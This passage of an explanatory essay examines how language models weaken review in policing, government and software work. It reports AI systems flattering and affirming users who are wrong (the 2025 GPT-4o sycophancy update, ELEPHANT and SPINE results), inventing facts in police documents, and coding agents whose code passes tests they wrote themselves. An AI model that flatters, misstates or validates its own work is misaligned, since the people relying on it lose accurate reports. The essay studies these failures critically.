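# Language models in government, policing and professional work: when automated validation replaces rigorous review

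## What counts as a real check, and where do language models now enter it?

Large language models are programs that generate text in response to written instructions. Civil servants, police officers, software developers and other professionals now use them to draft, summarise and check work that somebody then has to approve. Automated validation means treating a model's draft, agreement or approval, or a pass on an automatic test, as confirmation that the work is correct. In rigorous review, someone who is able and free to reject the work checks its claims and reasoning against independent evidence. The worry is that automated validation replaces rigorous review without anyone deciding that it should.

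In England in 2025, a decision to ban supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match rested partly on police intelligence, some of which later proved inaccurate. One item, about a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham, read like the rest of the intelligence, and nobody caught the error in time. The Chief Constable of West Midlands Police wrote in a letter that this "erroneous result" came from Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant that runs on a language model, and that the force had believed the match had been found only through Google. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, quote the letter and treat the item as a hallucination, a false or unsourced statement from a model that reads as fact.

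What does a check have to involve before anyone should treat its result as evidence that a document is right? Does a check still meet that standard when a language model does part of it?

### How a language model produces a false sentence

A language model estimates which word or word fragment is likely to come next in a text. Developers build one by passing a very large body of writing through a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and changing those numbers to improve its predictions. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Older language models generally needed further training for each new task, but large ones can take on many different tasks from a prompt, which is a typed instruction plus any context the user supplies.

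That basic procedure includes no step for looking up facts. A language model uses the same calculation to produce sentences about real and imaginary football matches, with the same grammar and assured tone.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why models keep producing false statements. The first is that where a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, ordinary classification error will produce some false ones. The second is that developers optimise models to do well on tests, and most tests reward a lucky guess more than an admission of ignorance. If a model has a one in five chance of getting a date right, and the test gives one mark for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess earns 0.2 marks on average and "I don't know" earns zero. A developer who optimises for the score therefore ends up with a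 model that guesses. Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom work at OpenAI, want the field to change how it scores its existing tests. They doubt that adding a few more tests for hallucination would help while the dominant tests still penalise uncertainty.

Developers can partly remedy this by connecting a model to a store of documents, so that it draws on them when it answers and can list its sources (retrieval-augmented generation). Calder and colleagues conclude that this lowers the risk without removing it, because the search may miss the right document or the model may still make mistakes when it writes the answer.

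These errors are hard for a reviewer to catch because they are so ordinary. In a trial at Hertfordshire Constabulary, a tool named ADA turned interviews into witness statements, and one statement described a woman as being "of average height and brown hair". Nobody in the interview had described her. Witness statements are full of such descriptions, so a reader who had only the statement would have had no reason to question this one. Omissions are even harder to catch because nothing in the statement shows that something is missing.

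### Validation and review

Validation is a signal that work is acceptable, such as a supervisor's signature, a pass from a set of software tests, or a model's reply that an argument is coherent. Organisations depend on such signals because nobody can re-examine everything. But a signature's value depends entirely on the supervisor's reading of the work, and it looks the same whether that reading took an hour or never happened.

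Whether a check deserves the name of rigorous review turns on five things: independence, access to sources, competence, time and the power to reject.

A check is independent if the reviewer has evidence that did not come from the thing under review. An officer who tests a Copilot answer by asking Copilot the same question again has mostly compared the text with itself, and so has a manager who checks that a summary makes sense without opening the original report. The reviewer therefore needs access to the sources. Calder and colleagues point out that spotting an omission or an invention in a generated witness statement depends partly on the memories of the people who were in the room. A supervisor who was not there and has no recording or transcript cannot do it. Summaries may have no agreed right answer, since two people can leave the same meeting with different views of its conclusions.

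Competence covers knowing the subject and knowing how the tool fails, and many users doubt themselves on the second. Among senior Irish civil servants who use AI, 68 per cent feel inadequately trained, according to a union survey reported in The Irish Times' *Use of artificial intelligence among senior civil servants ‘increasingly common’* (2026). Just under half of the union's 4,500 members took part, so the figure may not hold for the rest. In England and Wales, the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) announces a Copilot course that takes around ten minutes, with the slogan "Use. Check. Own." It asks officers to verify content by considering its source, sense and impact. This is sound advice, but only going back to the source would have exposed the error in the description of the woman in Hertfordshire. The description made sense, and thinking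 about its impact would have shown only that it mattered.

Of the conditions for a real check, time conflicts most with the reason for buying the tool. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which programmers spent 22 per cent of their time evaluating suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, and 14 per cent writing new code. An employer who counts the drafting time saved but not the checking time will set targets that leave no time for the check.

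A real check also requires the power to reject. Many laws and policies now require a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers who rely on this rule may confuse human presence with human judgement. He wants agencies to make the right to override a system usable in practice, and to test whether staff can still detect its failures after long exposure to it. His article is an opinion piece, though it draws on his own experiments on reliance. His concern is based on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or miss what it does not flag, instead of checking independently, which other research has also studied.

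Much ordinary human review also fails this standard. Calder and colleagues note that witness statements omit things even when no AI is involved, and that an automated tool might prompt people to look harder. They also cite known problems with the quality of the probation service's risk assessments and pre-sentence reports. The fair comparison for any new arrangement is with the review the organisation actually had, which may have been a quick read by a tired sergeant at the end of a shift.

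### Three routes into a check

In the simplest arrangement, a model drafts and a person reviews. Calder and colleagues list 15 policing tasks that forces could give to language models within about five years, many of which are already being trialled. The tasks include writing a witness statement from an interview transcript and preparing the case summary that prosecutors receive before a charging decision. Software development has moved furthest in this direction, and *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) uses Li and colleagues' description of the new arrangement, "agent-authored, human-reviewed". Reviewers who receive a finished draft have to go and find the sources, which they would usually have worked with along the way if they had written the document.

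A model can also give a second opinion on what a person wrote. One of the policing tasks on the same list is to read a witness statement and pick out the legal points, for a specific offence, that the statement has not yet addressed. This could help an officer who has forgotten one. The danger is that an officer may take an empty list as proof that nothing is missing. General-purpose assistants have a further problem, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

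Finally, one model can review another's output. In some transcription systems, a language model corrects the text from a speech-recognition model and the labels showing who spoke. Calder and colleagues cite research in which this step introduced more errors when the language model had no extra training for the job. In software, AI agents now comment on proposed code alongside human reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, developers adopted suggestions from human reviewers more often than those from AI agents.

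A coding agent can combine these arrangements in a single piece of work. Robbes and colleagues define a coding agent as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. The surrounding program sends the task to the model. If the reply contains a tool request, such as editing a file or running the project's tests, the program carries it out (sometimes after asking the user's permission), adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model marks the task as complete, often after the tests pass, and a person may see the work only then. If the agent also wrote the tests, as it sometimes does, a pass shows that the model's code meets the model's own tests, but not necessarily that it does what the user wanted.

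### How much use there is

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That total includes systems unrelated to language. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), an earlier report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, gives a separate count for generative AI, which produces text or images. It made up 282 of 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before.

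In the *Civil Service People Survey 2025*, which drew 343,961 responses from British officials, 27 per cent of staff in the median organisation said that AI tools saved them at least an hour a week. The share was 57 per cent in the science and technology department and 22 per cent in the tax authority. The survey had two questions about AI, one on time saved and one on how likely AI was to change people's jobs. Neither was about checking, so the results do not show whether staff saved time by drafting faster or by not reading the drafts.

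For policing, *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (2025) identifies 58 AI tools across the justice system, of which 26 per cent generate content. The tools are most common in the early, police-led stages and become less common as cases approach the courts. Content Guru's *UK police forces risk missing AI opportunities* (2025) reports that 59.5 per cent of forces were trialling or using generative AI, mainly for back-office work. That figure is based on replies to freedom-of-information requests, but it comes from a vendor with an interest in the subject and is probably out of date. According to the College of Policing, Copilot was available to forces in England and Wales through a national agreement by August 2026, although officers may not use it on evidential material without specific approval.

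Records of adoption are better in software, because coding agents often leave traces in their work. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, for configuration files, author credits and similar traces. They estimate that between 22.20 and 28.66 per cent had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026, a high share for tools that had spread only since early 2025. The search misses some adoption because users can switch the traces off, and it will also produce some false positives. *Who Finishes the Job?* reports nearly a million pull requests from agents in 2025. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can examine before they accept it, so each one gave them, at least formally, a chance to review the agent's work.

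### Measuring a check

Two quantities decide how many errors get through. Let *e* be the share of items that contain an error before review, and let the catch rate *c* be the share of those errors that the reviewer finds. If reviewers correct what they find and add no mistakes of their own, and each faulty item has one error, the escape rate, the share of all items still wrong after review, is

E = e(1 − c)

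In an invented example, 20 per cent of human drafts contain an error and reviewers catch 70 per cent of them, so E = 0.20 × 0.30 = 6 per cent. If a model halves the errors to 10 per cent but reviewers relax and catch only 30 per cent, E = 0.10 × 0.70 = 7 per cent. Slightly more finished documents then contain errors, even though half as many drafts do. With these figures, switching to the model reduces errors in finished documents only if reviewers catch more than 40 per cent of the errors in drafts. A vendor's accuracy claim covers only *e*, so a buyer who wants to know E also has to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

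E counts errors without regard to how serious they are. A misspelt street name counts the same as an invented description of a suspect, so an organisation would want separate figures for the errors that can change a decision. The formula also doesn't suit every task. Calder and colleagues give the example of searching a huge volume of video for a person on a bicycle. A tool will miss some frames, but if a manual search would take weeks, the realistic alternative may be no search at all.

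A second checker multiplies the escape rate by (1 − c₂), where c₂ is the share of the first checker's missed errors that the second one catches. In the example with human drafts, a second reviewer who also caught 70 per cent of the remaining errors would reduce the escape rate from 6 per cent to 1.8 per cent. But if both reviewers miss the same errors, a problem known as correlated errors, c₂ is zero and the rate stays at 6 per cent.

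## Why do people check less once a machine has given an answer?

A reviewer may catch fewer errors once a machine has offered an answer, even with the same training and access to the same evidence. Psychologists began studying this effect, called automation bias, in the 1990s, first in aircraft cockpits and later in medicine. As Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the problem is older than language models, so much of the evidence concerns gauges, alarms and scans. Fewer experiments have given professionals a language model's answers, and the most detailed of them involve doctors.

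### Omission and commission

Automation bias produces errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a sergeant forwards a generated case summary that leaves out the suspect's alibi. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when the sergeant accepts an invented confession in such a summary.

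Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simple computer flight simulation. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone, and press another when the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that displayed a message when something needed a response. The researchers told this group that the aid was very reliable but could fail, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

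Students using a computer aid responded to only 59 per cent of the six events it failed to report, while students without the aid responded to 97 per cent of them. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported that when the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the instruments on the same screen contradicted it.

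The aid still helped overall. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research, Skitka gives average scores of 88.7 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.7 without it. Her figures imply that, with the aid, people gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. A buyer who saw only the total scores would have been right to want the aid, but would not have known how badly its users did when it failed.

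Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight in which researchers triggered a false engine-fire message after reminding the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, even though they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of this research, explains automation bias mainly through attention. Even a diligent person with several tasks has to divide attention between them. If a machine is handling one task, it makes sense to look at that task less and spend the time on the others. This works well until the machine fails, when the person is no longer looking at the instrument that would show the failure.

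Skitka's students only partly fit this account. Those with the aid did no better at the joystick task than those without it and rated the work as equally hard, so any attention they took away from the gauges did not improve anything else the researchers measured. Students who believed more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map did tend to make more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they reported this belief after the session, and some may have been describing what they had just done rather than what caused it.

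Automation bias doesn't require a heavy workload either. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns pathologists' use of AI, notes that the bias also appears when people have only one task, and that difficulty verifying the output may contribute to it. It describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably.

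The effort of checking matters a great deal for written work. Skitka's students could check a message by glancing at another part of the screen, but someone checking a summary of a 90-page report has to open the report, find the passage and decide whether the summary represents it fairly. The students still missed two in five unreported events, so officials with an hour's reading ahead of them probably wouldn't do much better, though the simulation can't establish that.

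A reviewer who opens the report may still fail to check the summary against it. They may look at the right page without taking it in, because they already expect it to match the summary. Or they may notice the contradiction and decide that the machine is probably right. An organisation cannot detect either failure from records of who opened which document.

### Trust after a run of correct answers

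People place some trust in a tool that has been right many times. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists after building up this kind of trust. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly.

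The drop is very large, and experience reduced but did not eliminate it. But every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from that order. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and most hospitals would not keep a tool that is wrong in 12 cases out of 40. The experiment compared right with wrong suggestions, so it does not show how the same radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study that did measure unaided accuracy, and wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of its 223 health professionals significantly below that level.

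A reviewer of documents struggles to judge how far to trust a tool, because the evidence comes from the reviewer's own checks. Suppose that 5 per cent of drafts contain an error and a reviewer catches 40 per cent of those errors. The reviewer will then find an error in only 2 per cent of drafts, and the chance of finding none in 20 drafts in a row is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about two in three. All 20 drafts would look correct to the reviewer, but there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one of them is wrong. A reviewer who reads less carefully will see longer runs of this kind, which seem to justify even less careful reading.

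People can rely on a tool without thinking highly of it. Skitka's students believed that their aid reported about 81 per cent of events, when it reported 94 per cent, and they still depended on it. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a review of research on AI in government, similarly found that officials sometimes used algorithms they had misgivings about and sometimes didn't use ones they trusted. If all staff say in a survey that they are sceptical of a tool, that is therefore weak evidence that any of them check its answers.

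### Seeing the answer first

Anchoring is the tendency for an initial figure or suggestion to pull later judgements towards it. An official who has already decided that a benefit claim should succeed can compare that view with a machine's recommendation to refuse. If the official sees the recommendation first, they start from refusal and need a reason to change their mind, and the file often seems to contain reasons to refuse.

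*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tests the effect of this order in a simulation of welfare decisions. Four open-source language models took the place of human reviewers and decided whether applicants were eligible, while a set of equations tracked how each simulated reviewer's attention and trust changed over time. Across 16,070 decisions, the models corrected a smaller share of the algorithm's errors in routine cases if they saw its recommendation before forming a provisional view. The reduction ranged from 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Greater accuracy by the algorithm in routine cases also made the models rely on it more in unusual ones, but only when they saw its recommendation first.

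The paper presents these figures as directional evidence and as hypotheses for human experiments, and rightly warns against reading them as estimates of human behaviour. Language models learn from human writing and may reproduce a human habit, but they may also give weight to whatever appears early in a prompt for reasons unrelated to how officials think. The result is still directly relevant to agencies that have a language model review another system's recommendations.

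*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors got the AI's opinion first and others got it second. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources. Seeing the advice first evidently did not ruin doctors' judgement when the advice was good on average. But the trial's main result combines all cases, and anchoring does harm in the minority where the advice is wrong.

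### What doctors did with a language model's answers

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) separated those two kinds of case. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, for 736 decisions in all. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that lets a language model search guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cite what it finds. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

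Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Physicians more often abandoned a correct answer when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, even though citations are supposed to help people check an answer. Chanda and colleagues looked separately at the cases in which the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the citations seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians judged the support themselves, and some questions may have been harder in a way that made both the wrong answer and its citation more convincing. AI Consilium also cites an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which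 biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

In the same data, physicians made more avoidable mistakes by rejecting CORA's correct advice than by accepting its wrong advice. In 171 cases the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and the physician took its advice in 110 of them. In the other 61 the physician rejected a correct answer, compared with 23 cases in which the physician abandoned a correct answer for CORA's wrong one. Part of the reason is that CORA was usually right, so there was more good advice to reject than bad advice to accept. An organisation that worried only about excessive trust in CORA would have overlooked most of the avoidable mistakes.

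*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who worked without it. If the physicians who used the model had simply accepted its answers, they would have scored close to what it scored alone, so they cannot have been deferring blindly. They may have distrusted the model, or they may not have known how to use it well.

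These doctors were answering test questions for researchers, with no patients present and no queue waiting. Unlike an official editing a finished draft, Chanda's physicians had also committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. Their 82.6 per cent is probably better than the same system would produce in an office where staff see its draft first.

### When people resist, and when they agree too easily

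Research on public officials gives less support to a general automation bias. *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments, the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

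This is good evidence that officials do not defer to computers more than to human experts. It is weaker evidence about whether they check the advice, because people who defer equally to both would give the same result. Skitka's comparison group had no advice, so both sets of findings can be true.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a different problem in their second experiment, which had 904 participants. People were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype, such as a prediction that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority would perform poorly. This happened whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It resembles confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that support what one already believes.

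The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The scandal may well have made them wary. The experiment does not show whether Dutch officials would have behaved the same way before the scandal, or whether they will in ten years.

Selective adherence matters for review because an official who does it can still look independent. An official who overrides 30 per cent of a system's recommendations seems to be exercising judgement, but if they override only the ones that surprise them, nobody is examining the ones that confirm their suspicions. The official then approves those recommendations, even though they may reflect the official's own prejudice. Zerilli and colleagues report some evidence of selective adherence among bureaucrats and call it the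 "just like I thought" phenomenon.

Other studies also find professionals harder to mislead than the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Some other studies of this kind did find the bias, but it was much weaker. Many of the stronger results came from paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish fast. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had roughly 60 per cent lower odds of following a wrong AI recommendation than the general public.

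But discounting a machine's advice can also lead to mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Chanda's physicians also missed right answers because they discounted advice.

So the laboratory findings on students and paid volunteers probably overstate how often an experienced official will accept a wrong answer in familiar work, though the radiologists and pilots are a reason for caution. They were experts doing something close to their own jobs, and many of them still followed the machine when it was wrong. Having the contradicting evidence in plain view, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's civil servants did, may matter more than being an expert. The reviewer of a generated summary usually has to look for that evidence.

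### Better drafts and weaker review

Better drafts do not help if reviewers relax too much, and the limit is easy to calculate. A hypothetical office produces 1,000 documents, each with at most one error.

| | Drafts with an error | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker drafts, careful review | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Better drafts, relaxed review | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |

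The escape rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent, although the tool has halved the number of errors in the drafts. To do no worse than before, reviewers of the better drafts would have to catch 60 per cent of the errors. In general, if the error rate in drafts falls from *e* to *e′*, and reviewers used to catch a share *c*, the new catch rate has to be at least

c′ = 1 − (e / e′)(1 − c)

If only 2 per cent of drafts are wrong, the office could abolish review and still release no more errors than before. A lower catch rate therefore does not necessarily mean that more errors get through. How far it can fall before they do depends on how much the drafts have actually improved. None of the experiments above tracked both the drafts' error rate and the reviewers' catch rate as a tool improved, so the 40 per cent figure is an illustration, not an estimate.

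Many people who check less would reply that they are being sensible. Checking takes time, and there is little point in looking hard for errors that are hardly ever there. The reply can be put as a simple rule: check a draft if

e × c × L > k

where *k* is the cost of the check and *L* is the cost of an error that gets through. Suppose that a check takes 10 minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, and that each missed error causes three hours of extra work later. When 10 per cent of drafts are wrong, a check saves 14.4 minutes on average and is worth making. When 5 per cent are wrong, it saves 7.2 minutes and is not. A manager who insisted on checking every draft would be wasting the office's time. Zerilli and colleagues go further and argue that where a system performs substantially better than people, human interference can make the results worse.

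For internal notes and first drafts of routine letters, this reply often holds. It is much weaker in policing or welfare, where *L* can be larger. A missed error in a witness statement may do the suspect great harm without affecting the reviewer. A reviewer who counts only the extra work that comes back to the office will therefore see checking as pointless when it is still well worth doing. In the same example, if an error does harm equivalent to 30 hours of work, the check is worth 72 minutes even when only 5 per cent of drafts are wrong.

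The rule also requires someone to know *e*. Reviewers who have stopped checking can't estimate it, as the run of 20 apparently clean drafts showed, and a vendor's figure may have been measured on easier material. Even a correct estimate goes out of date when the vendor changes the model or the office uses it for something new.

An average error rate can also mislead when errors cluster. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 better drafts are routine and contain nine errors, while the other 100 are unusual cases and contain 41. The overall rate is still 5 per cent. A reviewer who learns from the routine drafts that the tool is nearly always right will check less carefully when an unusual case arrives, though about two in five of those are wrong. But the same figures show how checking less can be the better policy. If the reviewer accepts all the routine drafts unchecked and examines the 100 unusual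 ones with an 80 per cent catch rate, about 17 errors get through. Careful review of all the weaker drafts let 20 through and took ten times as much checking. This policy depends on the reviewer being able to tell in advance which drafts are unusual, and the Hertfordshire witness statement with the invented description looked routine.

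## Is a model's agreement evidence that the reasoning is sound?

In the experiments so far, a machine gave an answer and a person decided whether to accept it. An official can also write an argument, such as one for closing a local benefits office, and ask a language model whether it is sound. A reply that the case is clear and well reasoned is evidence for the argument only if the model would probably have replied differently to a bad one.

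The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It compares how often a model approves sound arguments with how often it approves unsound ones:

LR = P(approval | sound) / P(approval | unsound)

When the model approves an argument, the odds that it is sound are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If, for example, a model approves 95 per cent of sound arguments and 80 per cent of unsound ones, the ratio is about 1.19. For an argument that was as likely to be sound as not, the model's approval raises the probability that it is sound only from 50 to about 54 per cent.

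An objection from the same model is much more informative. It objects to 5 per cent of sound arguments and 20 per cent of unsound ones, so an objection lowers the probability that the argument is sound from 50 to 20 per cent. The official should therefore take the model's rare objections seriously and give little weight to its approval, though anyone hoping for approval will be tempted to do the reverse. Ten independent approvals would raise the probability from 50 to about 85 per cent, but ten replies from one model are not independent, so asking again doesn't solve the problem.

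Research on sycophancy mostly measures how often models approve of things they should not. This rate, *u*, limits how much a model's approval can count as evidence. Even if a model approved every sound argument, the ratio of its approval rates for sound and unsound arguments could not exceed 1/*u*, so its approval could not raise a 50% chance that an argument is sound above 1/(1 + *u*).

### How training rewards agreement

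After a model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it to give replies that people find useful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's method. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. The model then writes responses to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, and others measure whether users like it.

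People tend to like agreement. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, examined datasets that developers use to train language models, in which people had chosen the better of two responses. For 1,445 requests for advice, 38 per cent of the preferred responses validated the user's feelings, compared with 33 per cent of the rejected ones.

That gap is small, but training can enlarge it. The usual mathematical model of preferences gives each response a reward *r* and assumes that

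P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If people choose an agreeable response over a critical one 55 per cent of the time, its reward is about 0.2 higher. Training favours responses with higher rewards, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. At the mathematical optimum, the odds of an agreeable response rise by a factor of e^(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, so a model that began with an even chance of agreeing would agree 88 per cent of the time. These numbers are also illustrative. Real training stops short of the optimum, and rewards for correct answers discourage agreement when the user is wrong.

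That balance failed at OpenAI on 24 and 25 April 2025, when the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The updated model's responses flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

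The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment a week after the release, OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The assessment did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's review before the launch was itself a case of automated validation. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour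 block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

### How often models affirm people, and what that does

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people on requests for personal advice. One dataset had 3,027 general questions. Another had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong, and readers had decided that all of them were. The third had 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

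On the general questions, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48 percentage points higher. Models affirmed 51 per cent of the Reddit posters whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful or dishonest acts. The Decoder describes one Reddit poster who hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

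The headline figure from this work, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", appears to be a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. The rates for general questions and harmful acts also leave out replies that took no clear side. For the general questions, only 885 of the median model's replies took a clear side.

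Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as someone Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model set up to either affirm or criticise their actions. The table compares participants who received affirmation with those who received criticism.

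| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People also preferred the replies that affirmed them, rating their quality 9 to 15 per cent higher. In the first and third experiments, they were 13 per cent more likely to want to use the affirming model again. They also trusted its competence and integrity more, and some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their view. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well a model reviews arguments, and training on it will tend to produce more affirmation.

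Telling participants that a reply came from AI did not reduce the effect of affirmation on their judgement, although they rated a reply lower if they believed a machine had written it. Whether the tone was warm or neutral also made no significant difference to their judgement, so removing compliments from an office assistant's replies probably wouldn't solve the problem if the assistant still approved everything.

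The experiments had no group that received a neutral reply or no reply, so some of the gap between affirmation and criticism may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where people could draw on their own memories of the conflict.

### Approval for both sides

A model that clears someone whom Reddit readers condemned may have different moral standards from theirs. *ELEPHANT* tests for this with 1,591 pairs of stories. Each pair consists of a story by someone whom readers had judged not to be in the wrong and a GPT-4o rewrite of it from the other person's side. A model with consistent standards might side with either person, but it should not clear both. On average, the 11 models cleared both in 48 per cent of pairs.

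A model that clears both people has cleared the one in the wrong, so *u* is at least 48 per cent on average. If a person had an even chance of being in the right, approval in this test could therefore have raised that chance to at most 68 per cent. The limit is 87 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which cleared both sides in only 15 per cent of pairs, and 60 per cent for the smallest Llama model, which did so in 68 per cent. An office can therefore learn little about the particular tool it has bought from an average for "AI". *ELEPHANT* shares several authors and two datasets with the experiments on personal conflicts, so it isn't independent confirmation of the other results.

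In the paper's tests, models accepted the user's framing of a general advice question 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people. They also failed to question 86 per cent of a set of statements chosen for containing unsupported assumptions. Someone in an office might ask how best to present the savings from a new procedure when nobody has established that it saved anything. The model can give excellent advice on presentation without mentioning that the savings are unproven, and leave the user feeling that they have been reviewed.

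### Current models

The models in those tests date from 2025 or earlier. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in September 2026, including four commercial models. Another language model played a user who was confidently wrong about either a fact or a stereotype. This simulated user never conceded and had to make a new argument in each message. Each conversation ended when the tested model stated the false claim as a general truth in its own voice, or after its 25th reply. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the tested model stated the false claim this way, out of 100 conversations of each kind.

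| Model | False facts, within 5 replies | False facts, within 25 | Stereotypes, within 5 | Stereotypes, within 25 |
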